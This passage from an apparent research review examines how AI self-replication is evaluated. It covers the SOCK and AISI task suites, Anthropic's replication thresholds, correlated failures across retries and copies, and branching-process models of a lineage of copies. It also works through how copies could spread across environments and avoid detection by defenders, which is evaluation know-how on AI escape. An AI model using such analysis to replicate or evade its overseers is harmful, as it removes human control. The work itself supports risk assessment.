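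AISI considers current systems unlikely to replicate successfully under real conditions. The report lists simplified tasks, delays, costs and the difficulty of making systems work together as reasons why a test result may not carry over. Simplified tasks raise the scores, but the scores could also understate models' ability, because AISI often had no access to fine-tuning, didn't give models as much computing power as they could use while answering, and didn't always build special scaffolds. Nobody has measured the effects of simplified tasks or limited elicitation well enough to correct the scores for them.

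### Levels in SOCK

Other researchers have reported results as levels. In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on five small tasks and placed each task on two scales from 0 to 5. On the replication scale, level 0 is copying a file, level 1 is starting a new process, level 2 is copying into another container (an isolated software environment that can share a machine with others), and level 5 is managing copies across many systems. On the persistence scale, level 0 is a process that ends when its parent does, level 1 is a background process, level 2 is a scheduled restart, and level 5 is persistence in the hardware.

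The models passed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task, or 65%, and reached level 2 on both ladders. However, no task required an agent to create a copy in another container that could restart itself. The level 2 replication task only required the agent to copy its code to another container and report where it had put it, so the copy didn't have to run or persist. The level 2 persistence task took place entirely in the original container.

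A level summarizes results well when the tasks form a ladder, meaning that a model that passes a hard task would also pass every easier one. Evaluators can check this by running all the tasks and counting the exceptions, and Raizada and colleagues had every model attempt every task. But with two ladders, evaluators also need tasks that rank high on both. The suite had no tasks for obtaining money and computing power because the researchers found this too complex to simulate.

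SOCK also combines the tasks into a single "R-score". It scores each task by multiplying factors for success, speed, avoiding detection and quality of reasoning, with a penalty for using too many resources. The overall score is the geometric mean of the five task scores, which is the fifth root of their product. A geometric mean ranks models in the same order as the product does, but it doesn't estimate end-to-end success. If a model has an 80% chance of succeeding at each of four independent steps, the geometric mean is 80%, but its chance of completing all four is about 41%.

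Strangely, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks but came last in the resulting ranking, with a score of 7.58. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed only two and tied for first place at 52.76 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed all five. Raizada and colleagues explain that very low scores on two tasks pulled down Gemini 2.5 Pro's geometric mean, and that these scores are consistent with the model being slow and going far over its resource budget.

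A failed run earns half credit for its progress, so an agent that fails halfway through a task still gets a quarter of the marks for success. People usually multiply scores so that failing a necessary step brings the total to zero, but partial credit removes that effect. The formula therefore penalizes failure lightly and slowness heavily. Raizada and colleagues say they are measuring efficiency, which might help predict how easily defenders could catch a replicating agent. The number of tasks passed is a better guide to whether an agent can replicate at all, although each pass or failure appears to rest on a single attempt.

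### Anthropic's 50% threshold

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) tied a safety commitment to a combined score. A model would count as showing early signs of autonomous replication if it reached a "50% aggregate success rate" on a list of tasks. This was one of two ways a model could reach ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's AI safety levels. Anthropic committed to pausing training and analysing the risk if a model crossed the threshold before the stricter security for that level was ready.

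Under the rule in the appendix, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks, which meant three of the five. The phrase suggests success in half of all attempts, but a model could have met the threshold with one success on each of three tasks, which is 3 successes in 50 attempts, or 6%. It could also have missed the threshold with 20 successes in 50, or 40%, if it always solved two tasks and never solved the others. Anthropic's 50% therefore can't be compared with AISI's 60%.

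Anthropic was so lenient because it expected that developers could easily improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time, and it wanted the test to give a warning before a model became dangerous. It evaluated models each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and aimed for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase. It also wrote that a model at this level would probably not persist in the real world or get past even simple security measures.

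Counting passes is defensible for an alarm, because a false alarm leads to an investigation, while a missed one could do far more harm. But the rule ignored which tasks the model passed, so a model could have met the threshold without passing the task closest to replication. The five tasks, which Anthropic described as placeholders, ranged from adding a feature to an open-source web framework to spreading a working agent across undefended machines on a test network. Each would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours.

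One early objection was that the policy treated the ability "as defined by" the score. Taken literally, this meant a model that fell short would lack the ability by definition, even if the evaluators had failed to bring it out. The objector wanted the policy to keep the ability separate from the tests for it. This matters most when a result is just under the threshold, because that is when a developer is most tempted to treat the matter as settled. The policy required strong elicitation, including fine-tuning and having a human read the transcripts to find out why the model failed. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

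Anthropic dropped the rule 13 months later, when version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the threshold with a checkpoint. The checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation, but not automatically to stricter safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and now believed that the abilities it had first listed didn't call for ASL-3 protection.

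Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance. It wrote that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Instead, the company would have to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below a threshold.

Anthropic rewrote its policy again in February 2026. The thresholds in version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, and do not include a replication score. The company says it can't yet specify in much detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it recommends that developers give a strong argument that the risk is low.

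An argument can take into account which component a model failed and whether other routes remain open, neither of which mattered under the 2023 rule of three passes out of five. However, outsiders could have checked that rule against published results in a few minutes, whereas checking an argument takes expertise and access. Anthropic plans to have outside reviewers assess its risk reports and publish their disagreements, and the value of the new approach will depend a good deal on how much those reviewers get to see.

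## Failures that occur together, retries and copies

Multiplying separately measured pass rates gives the probability of completing the whole chain only if the steps are independent, and an agent's failures often share causes. The steps of one run share an environment, so a tightly locked machine can make all of them harder. Repeated attempts face the same task, so an agent that misreads the instructions once may misread them every time. Copies of a model have identical weights, so whatever stops one may stop the others. An evaluator who ignores these shared causes will tend to underestimate how often an agent completes a chain of steps and overestimate how much it gains from retries and extra copies.

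### Steps that share an environment

Suppose easy and hard environments are equally common, and an agent passes each of four steps 95% of the time in easy ones and 25% of the time in hard ones. Each step has an overall pass rate of 60%, so an evaluator who multiplies the four rates gets an end-to-end rate of 13%. But the agent completes 81% of its runs in easy environments (0.95⁴) and 0.4% in hard ones (0.25⁴), an average of about 41%.

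The conditional pass rates in these runs are 60%, 80%, 90% and 94%. They rise, even though the agent isn't improving, because most runs in hard environments end early and the later steps take place almost entirely in easy ones.

The same overlap lowers the chances of an agent that needs only one success. If the four steps were alternative routes with the same pass rates, at least one would work 97% of the time under independence, but only 84% of the time with this mix of environments. The average number of failures is 1.6 out of 4 in both cases, but dependence concentrates them in the same runs, so more runs have no failures and more have four.

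*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) proves that this holds in general under association, a strong form of positive dependence. Suppose two steps each fail 5% of the time and their failures have a correlation of about 0.3. The chance that at least one fails is 8.3%, compared with 9.75% if the failures were independent, so a chain that needs both steps is more likely to succeed. But the chance that both fail rises from 0.25% to 1.7%, which makes a backup less useful.

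Positive correlation between every pair of steps doesn't guarantee that a chain fails less often than it would if the steps were independent. In Li's counterexample, three steps each fail half the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.08. The chain could fail 73% or 96% of the time, depending on how the three failures overlap, compared with 87.5% if they were independent. So an evaluator can't correct the product of the steps' success rates just by measuring pairwise correlations, and needs to record which steps failed in which environment.

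Li also measured the dependence in a two-step task, in which six open models classified network traffic and then identified the variant of an attack. The correlation between the steps was initially very high only because the second label was a renaming of the first in all 20,958 samples. When the second step was a separate task, the correlation averaged 0.30, with a value close to zero on one dataset and 0.58 on the other. It was about as strong when different models handled the two steps, so Li attributes it to some samples being hard for every model. A replication evaluator could create the same false correlation by scoring "the copy started" and "the copy answered a request" as separate steps, since a copy that never started can't answer.

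Steps can also be negatively dependent. If an agent has a fixed budget, spending more on one step leaves less for the next, and the product of the steps' success rates would then overestimate the end-to-end rate.

### Repeated attempts at one task

An agent with a 30% pass rate might have a 30% chance on every task, or it might always solve three tasks in ten and never solve the rest. Its pass@10 is 97% in the first case and 30% in the second.

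To tell these cases apart, evaluators can also measure the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed, called pass^k. For k = 3, it would be 2.7% in the first case and 30% in the second. *Bank-World* (2026), which tests agents on banking tasks, notes that attempts must be independent given the task for pass^k to be the probability that k fresh attempts all succeed. This is a weaker assumption than independence among all attempts in the test. Flips of one biased coin are independent of each other, but if the coin was drawn at random from a bag of coins with different biases, getting three tails makes a fourth more likely.

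Results on other benchmarks fall between the two extremes. In *IDA-Bench* (2025), a test of data analysis, DeepSeek-V3 passed 25% of tasks on a single attempt and 5% on all three attempts. The second figure would be about 1.6% if the model had a 25% chance of passing on every attempt at every task, and 25% if it always solved some tasks and never solved the rest. The actual figure is much closer to 1.6%, so luck played a large part in the model's successes.

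*CWE-bench* (2026) reports very different results. Agents had four attempts at each of 250 tasks that involved repairing security weaknesses in software. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all four attempts at 138 tasks, on one to three attempts at 44, and on none at 68. Its pass rate per attempt was therefore at least 60%. If the tasks had been equally hard, it would have failed all four attempts on no more than 7 of them.

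An agent's pass rate on one attempt doesn't determine how much it gains from retries. Claude Opus 5.5 was within three percentage points of Astra on one attempt, but it passed some attempts and failed others on 66 tasks, and it solved 79% of all tasks at least once, compared with Astra's 73%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was 6.6 points behind Astra on one attempt but slightly ahead on four attempts.

Retries also helped little in a larger experiment with Qwen3.8-Max on about 3,000 scientific computing tasks. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports that the model solved 22.8% of tasks on its first attempt and 27.9% within three. Independent attempts at equally hard tasks would have reached 54%. This comparison is rough because the later attempts succeeded less often, and the two together produced only slightly more successes than the first alone. But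 in 20 of the 46 families of tasks, the model solved nothing in three attempts.

Retries can add almost nothing to an agent's chance of success. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read saved web pages about nine chemicals and list the official hazard statements, ten times per chemical. The small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed all ten runs on three chemicals and passed every run on the other six, so its pass rate and its pass@10 were both 67%. The researchers had set this model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, so its runs should be nearly identical. An agent that varies its approach should gain more from retries.

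### The beta-factor model

A common-cause failure occurs when one underlying cause makes several steps, attempts or copies fail together. Engineers encountered this problem in backup systems. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on it and date the first guideline to 1975.

The simplest way to allow for failures that occur together is Fleming's beta-factor model, which splits a component's failures into independent ones and common-cause ones that disable the whole group of backups. The beta factor, β, is the common-cause share. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes the model as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems.

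Tunctürk and colleagues give a version that works for large failure probabilities. If one attempt fails with probability q, then the shared cause has probability c = βq. When the shared cause is absent, each attempt fails independently with probability i = (q − c)/(1 − c). For n attempts at a task, this gives

chance that all n attempts fail = c + (1 − c) × iⁿ

For the agent with a 30% pass rate, q is 70%. The model gives these results for ten attempts:

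| β | Shared cause (c) | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 65% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |

With β at 0.5, pass@10 is already almost at its ceiling of 65%, so more attempts would barely raise it. Even a β of 0.1 triples the chance that all ten attempts fail, from 3% to 9%.

The results for GPT-6 Astra on *CWE-bench* imply a β between about 0.67 and 0.86, if most of the 68 tasks it never solved are beyond its ability. That is large, but it applies to repairing software, and β could be quite different for renting a server. More attempts would help to check this estimate. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that success over many attempts indicates whether an agent can ever solve a task, while success over a few also reflects luck.

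### Swain and Guttmann's levels of dependence

The beta-factor model suits backups with a single shared cause of failure. For a sequence of tasks, nuclear engineers can use a method from the study of human error. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (Sandia National Labs, 1983) defines five levels of dependence between one task and the next. Each level has a formula that uses k, the chance of failing a task on its own, to calculate the chance of failing it after failing the previous one. The formulas for success after success have the same form, with the success rate in place of k.

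The table applies them to an agent with a 60% pass rate. One column covers a chain of four steps, and the other covers four attempts at one step.

| Level | Chance of failing after a failure | All four steps succeed | At least one of four attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 13% | 97% |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 14% | 97% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 17% | 95% |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 31% | 86% |
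| Complete | 1 | 60% | 60% |

High dependence gives a conditional pass rate of 80% at the second step, which matches the example of easy and hard environments above. But it gives 31% for the whole chain, compared with the example's 41%, because Swain and Guttmann let only the immediately preceding task affect the next one. In the example, an agent that has passed three steps is very probably in an easy environment, and the three passes together are stronger evidence of that than the last one alone.

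To choose a level, an analyst considers how close two tasks are in time and space, how closely their functions are related, and how similar the people doing them are. In their 1980 draft for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Swain and Guttmann give the example of someone checking a tax return. Adding a column again in the same order will probably repeat a mistake, so adding it in the opposite order is a better check. Waiting a day makes the second calculation nearly independent of the first, but the person will probably still misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

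Restarting an agent with an empty history removes the effects of an unlucky early choice, but the agent still has the same weights and the same unclear documentation. Using different software or instructions might make a new attempt more independent than a restart does.

The draft also gives an example in which assuming independence greatly underestimates the risk. A technician calibrates three devices with test equipment that he sets up wrongly one time in a hundred. After a wrong setup, he adjusts the first device without suspicion. Nine times in ten he becomes suspicious when the second also needs adjusting, but otherwise he miscalibrates all three. This happens in about one job in 1,000, whereas treating the three errors as independent 1% errors would give one in a million.

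Engineers have used the numbers in the five formulas of THERP, the handbook's method, unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park (2026) write in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that nobody has documented a technical basis for them. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, object that the levels don't consistently cover the range of possible dependence. For example, if an agent passes one step 90% of the time and the next one 60% of the time, its pass rate at the second step after passing the first can't exceed 67%, but the formula for "complete" dependence would put it at 100%.

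Yang and Park propose estimating the level from data instead. If w trials fail the first task and m of those also fail the second, then

degree of dependence = (m − wk) / (w × (1 − k))

where 0 is independence and 1 is complete dependence. In experiments with students operating a simulated nuclear plant, their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on only one or two joint failures, so the spread may be largely noise.

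AI evaluators can collect far more data than this, because they can run an agent as often as their budget allows. Suppose they test two steps separately in the same 50 environments, with a fresh setup for each test. The agent fails each step in 20 environments and fails both in 14. If the failures were independent, it would fail both in about 8. The formula gives (14 − 8)/(20 × 0.6), or 50%, which is high dependence. Testing the steps in unrelated environments can't produce this estimate, even with thousands of attempts.

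### Errors across different models

Switching to a different model makes failures overlap less, but they are still far from independent. On *CWE-bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never did, and Astra solved 17 that Opus never did. Both failed on 35 tasks, compared with about 14 expected if their failures were independent. Opus, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon all failed on 24 tasks, compared with two or three expected under independence. Using all three still helped, since together they solved 226 tasks, while the best single model solved 198.

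Studies of question answering find the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that accurate models do so more often than weak ones. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

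*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models missed a question on a Colombian law test, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. An agent could benefit from nearly all of this variety among models if it can check whether something worked, but it might do better to rely on its best model if it has to choose by consensus.

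Tunctürk and colleagues also tried a vote of three models. On the chemicals with several hazard statements, the vote failed in 1 of 70 runs, while the best model alone failed in none. They estimate that a voting step that failed 5% of the time would largely erase the vote's advantage over the middle model. Any part that all the attempts depend on has this effect. For example, three agents that share one cloud account all stop when the provider closes it.

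Li's point about pairs also holds in real data, where even detailed correlations can understate how often everything fails together. All 67 models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between all pairs of models predicted 2.3%. The number of problems is small, but the prediction is still below the 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%.

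Most of these measurements come from questions with a fixed answer, and multiple-choice questions exaggerate agreement because they offer only a few wrong options. The *CWE-bench* results are more relevant to replication because its agents work on software over several steps. Attempts by copies of one model are presumably at least as dependent as attempts by different models.

### Copies as a branching process

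Whether an agent can keep replicating depends mainly on how many successors each copy produces before somebody removes it. A branching process models a population in which each member independently produces a random number of successors. One of the first such models grew out of Francis Galton's interest in how family names die out.

If copies produce one successor or fewer on average, the lineage eventually dies out, unless every copy produces exactly one. It may still become sizeable before it dies out. With an average of 0.8 successors per copy, one copy leads to five copies on average, counting itself. If the average is above one, the lineage can grow, but it can also die out early by chance.

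Suppose each copy makes 20 independent tries before removal, and each try succeeds with probability p. A try leads to no lasting line if it fails, or if it succeeds but the successor's own line dies out. The extinction probability x is therefore the smallest solution of

x = (1 − p + px)²⁰

With p at 6%, each copy produces 1.2 successors on average, and the chance of extinction starting from a single copy is about 67%. Starting with five independent copies reduces it to 14%. With p at 15%, each copy produces three successors on average, and the chance of extinction starting from a single copy is only about 5%.

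Suppose the 15% is an average over environments, where half block every copy and in the rest each try succeeds 30% of the time. If each lineage stays in the environment where it began, the chance of extinction is about 50%, not 5%, because half of all lineages never make a second copy. The other half produce an average of six successors per copy and almost never die out. A 15% pass rate is consistent with either chance of extinction, so the evaluator needs to know whether conditions change between tries.

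If each copy instead lands in its own environment and makes all its tries there, the chance of extinction from a single founding copy is almost unchanged, at about 52%. With ten founding copies it falls to 0.15%, because at least one will probably find an open environment. If all ten face the same block, it stays at 50%, so spreading out protects a lineage only against obstacles that differ between environments.

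Extinction is also more likely if a copy's own tries succeed or fail together. When this is true of all 20 tries, each with a 6% chance of success, the average is still 1.2 successors, but 94% of copies produce none and the rest produce 20. The chance of extinction is then about 98%, compared with 67% if the tries are independent.

Air and colleagues ran a chain of replications, or hops, in which the latest copy produces the next. The success rate per hop differs from the average number of successors per copy, which also depends on how many tries a copy gets before somebody removes it.

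Copies closely fit the NRC's definition of a common-cause component group, a set of similar components with a high potential to fail from the same cause. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) similarly assumes that agents with the same base model and prompt all succeed or fail together with some probability, and otherwise act independently.

A branching process leaves out shared causes of failure that remove every copy at once. If defenders have a 10% chance in each generation of finding something that identifies every copy and using it to remove them all, at most 35% of lineages last ten generations (0.9¹⁰), however fast they grow. Similarity can also help the copies, because a method that works on one machine will probably work on others with the same configuration.

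### Failures that get a copy caught

In all the calculations so far, a failed attempt has no effect beyond using up that attempt. That is reasonable for a mistyped command, but not for an attempt that might alert a cloud provider or a machine's owner.

Suppose each try succeeds with probability s, gets the copy caught and removed with probability d, and otherwise changes nothing. The copy then succeeds at least once before removal with probability s/(s + d). With s at 6% and d at 5%, that is 55%, even with no limit on the number of tries. If the copy were never caught and removed, 50 independent tries would give it a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

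The average number of successors is s/d, so the lineage can grow only if a try is more likely to succeed than to get the copy caught. With s at 6% and d at 5%, the average is 1.2, the same as with 20 tries at 6% and no risk of being caught. But the chance of extinction is d/s, or 83%, compared with 67% for the 20 tries, because many copies get caught before they produce any successors. Halving d would double the average number of successors, just as doubling s would. A defender who notices twice as many failed tries can therefore cancel out a doubling of the agent's success rate.

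One detection might also lead to the removal of every copy, if the defenders learn what to look for. In that case, extra copies put the whole lineage at greater risk, though they still protect it against accidents that affect one machine. If each copy makes one attempt a day with an independent 5% chance of detection, a single copy gets through the day undetected 95% of the time. The chance that every copy goes undetected falls to 36% with 20 copies and 0.6% with 100.

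An evaluator can use pass@k for steps where an agent can fail unnoticed, but needs estimates of both s and d for steps where somebody may be watching. Component tests in a sandbox usually provide only s. To estimate d, evaluators would have to add realistic monitoring and record which failed tries it detects.

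## How errors build up over long chains

A component test usually covers a short task, whereas a replication attempt may require hundreds of actions. An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail most long attempts if every mistake ends the attempt. How well component scores predict success over a long chain therefore depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and how many of them it corrects.

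### Success after n steps

Suppose an agent passes each step with probability p, independently of the others, and can't recover from an error. The product of its pass rates over n steps is then pⁿ. To find how many steps it can complete at a chosen success rate s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Pass rate per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps completed at 50% success | Steps completed at 80% success |
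|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | about 7 | about 2 |
| 99% | 37% | about 69 | about 22 |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 693 | about 223 |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 6,900 | about 2,200 |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets an agent complete a chain about ten times longer with the same chance of success. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out that tests of single steps hide this effect, because a rise from 99% to 99.9% looks like less than one percentage point. Component tests of replication are too small to detect such a rise. With ten attempts at a step, an agent with a 99% pass rate gets a perfect score about 90% of the time, compared with 99% of the time for an agent with a 99.9% pass rate.

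In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun used the formula to argue that autoregressive language models are doomed. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the text so far. According to PPC Land, LeCun wrote in his slides that an n-token answer is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the chance that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. He also stated there that this assumes independent errors.

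Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether real systems meet its assumptions that errors are independent and can't be undone. A model that reasons in writing can notice a wrong estimate and replace it. An agent can run a program, read the error message and fix the program. In both cases the chance that the work is currently wrong rises and then falls, which the formula doesn't allow.

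### Errors that the agent repairs

If an agent makes an error with probability e at each step and repairs a share r of its errors before they do lasting damage, its effective error rate is e × (1 − r). An agent that errs on 5% of steps and repairs 80% of its errors has an effective error rate of 1%. Over 32 steps, the length of one simulated network attack that evaluators use, it would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 19% without repairs.

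Longer chains require much more reliable error repair. To have a 50% chance of completing 1,000 steps with the same 5% error rate, the agent would have to repair 98.6% of its errors.

Agents seem to be good at fixing obvious errors. *ASIWorld* (2026) placed agents in a persistent survival game and found that every agent that began to starve eventually found food and ate. When the game rejected a builder's chosen site, the builder always eventually started a project at a valid one, though such recoveries often took a lot of trial and error. The same agents had trouble preparing for later stages when no error message prompted them, and they lost track of details they had read early on.

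An agent can repair only the errors it notices. A failed software installation on a new server produces an error message immediately, but an agent that forgets to save a key file, as one did in the 2023 tests by ARC Evals, may not find out until it can no longer log in. Suppose an agent makes an error on 5% of steps, and one error in five produces no visible sign. Even if the agent repaired every visible error, its effective error rate would be 1% per step, and it would complete a 500-step chain less than 1% of the time.

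Silent errors also tend to spread. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that build on an early mistake, such as a missing filter or a wrong identifier, as if it were correct, then patch the symptoms locally without rechecking the original assumption. Agents may be especially poor at catching their own mistakes. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites a benchmark on which they were worse at detecting and recovering from their own errors than at recognising external ones.

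Better software around the model can help it recover from errors. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves matching checkpoints of the agent's history and its environment. After an error, the agent can return to an earlier state and keep what it learned from the failed attempt. This raised success rates on long engineering assignments across several models. But it works only where the system controls the environment. A replicating agent could restore a machine it runs, but it couldn't reopen an account that a cloud provider has closed or undo an alert that an administrator has already seen.

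### Ord's half-life model

Counting steps is an awkward way to measure a task's length because agents divide the same job into different numbers of actions. METR instead uses the time a skilled human needs. Its contractors attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs each agent about six times per task and fits a curve of success rate against human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

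Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. The hazard rate is the chance of a fatal error per unit of task length, given success so far. If it is constant, success falls exponentially, like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life:

success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/h)

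An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The model is the compounding formula with the number of steps replaced by the minutes a human would need for the task. It describes an agent that has to get past many small obstacles and can't recover from failing at one. Ord thought the model's fit to METR's data suggested that AI agents fail in this way.

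The model has only one free parameter, so an evaluator can test it by comparing two horizons. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)), and the 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. Ord compared the first prediction with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 0.25 and judged the difference to be within the margin of error.

Later models fit worse:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
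|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (prediction) | any | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (old task suite) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at most 0.19 |

All the horizons are METR's estimates. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes the pair for GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the pair for Opus 4.5. The ratio for Mythos Preview is an upper limit because METR's tasks are too short to measure its 50% horizon properly.

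The gap for Opus 4.5 is very large. With a half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes, it should have succeeded on 94% of 27-minute tasks, not 80%. The 80% horizon instead gives a half-life of 84 minutes, with which the model should have succeeded on only 9% of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes.

Noise explains some of the gap below 0.32. METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and the bottom of that range would give a ratio of 80% horizon to 50% horizon of about 0.25. After moving to a larger task suite, METR (2026) raised its estimates by 11% for Opus 4.5 and 55% for GPT-5. But noise should also push some models above 0.32, and none of the models here is above it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, had also found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons,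 or ratios of about 0.17 to 0.25.

### Tasks of mixed difficulty

The low ratios could arise even if the hazard is constant within every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 24 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half. Its 50% horizon over the mix is about 3 hours 25 minutes, and its 80% horizon is 41 minutes, a ratio of 0.20. The agent fails some short tasks because they are from the harder half, and it completes some very long ones because they are from the easier half. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote.

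METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This limits what an evaluator can infer about replication, which is a single task. The curve averages over tasks that the agent always solves and tasks that it never solves, and it doesn't show which group replication belongs to. So an evaluator can't skip the components, estimate that a skilled human needs, say, four hours to set up a copy, and read the success rate off the curve. An identity check, for example, takes a person a few minutes, but the models AISI tested in 2025 failed it completely.

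Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another problem with using human time to measure difficulty. They refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost steadily elsewhere. An agent therefore needs to improve much less to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

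### Whether the hazard changes during a task

The other explanation for low ratios is that the hazard falls as a task goes on, so that an agent which has survived the start is less likely to fail later. Hamilton (2026) tested this by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival:

success on a task of length t = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

Here λ sets the overall scale of the hazard, which is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Better models had lower hazards overall, but their k was no closer to the human value.

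This persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant-hazard model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord wrote that a falling-hazard model would probably replace it, because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A k of 0.6 implies a ratio of 0.15 between the 80% and 50% horizons, which is much closer to the measured ratios. The ratio for Opus 4.5 was still unexplained. At 0.09, it would require a k of about 0.48, but Hamilton's estimate of its k was similar to those for other models.

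The choice of curve matters little near the 50% horizon but a great deal far from it. The table shows three curves for a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours. METR fits log-logistic curves, and the one here has the same 80% horizon as the Weibull curve.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 100-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 h 13 min | 9 min | 0.1% |
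| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1 h 31 min | 31 s | 6% |
| Log-logistic | 1 h 31 min | 69 s | 16% |

Hamilton found that the Weibull and log-logistic curves fit the available data about equally well, but Ord notes that the fitted Weibull curve's 99% horizon is one-twentieth of the log-logistic curve's.

The last column matters for judging whether an agent could ever make a copy, since an agent that can try repeatedly may need to succeed only once. Under a constant hazard, a very long operation would look practically impossible for this agent, but under the other curves it would not. The 99% column matters more for judging whether the agent could keep a copy running, which requires doing routine jobs reliably.

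Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that none of these fits can show whether the hazard falls over the course of a task. Given the right mix of easy and hard tasks, a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task could produce a log-logistic curve with a ratio below one quarter, as METR's curves have for recent models, so fitting the curve more precisely wouldn't show which one did.

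Repeated runs of the same task can help test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, four successes in four runs should be as likely as one success on a task four times as long, so the horizon for succeeding four times out of four should be a quarter of the ordinary one. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Success on a given task therefore seems to fall faster with task length than a constant hazard would predict, which is the opposite of what a falling hazard would produce.

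Zhao analysed METR's runs and found no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the analysis pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer data, it did so for nine of the ten strongest models. But it did so for none of the ten when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, and for none of the six that could be analysed when Zhao used only tasks with estimated times. The conclusion also assumes that repeated runs are independent given the task and that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. Zhao acknowledges that the data can't verify these assumptions.

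Even if the result holds, the cause may be that human time is a poor measure of difficulty, rather than that errors build up. A task that takes a person twice as long might be more than twice as hard for an agent. To separate these explanations, researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths.

### When models see their own errors

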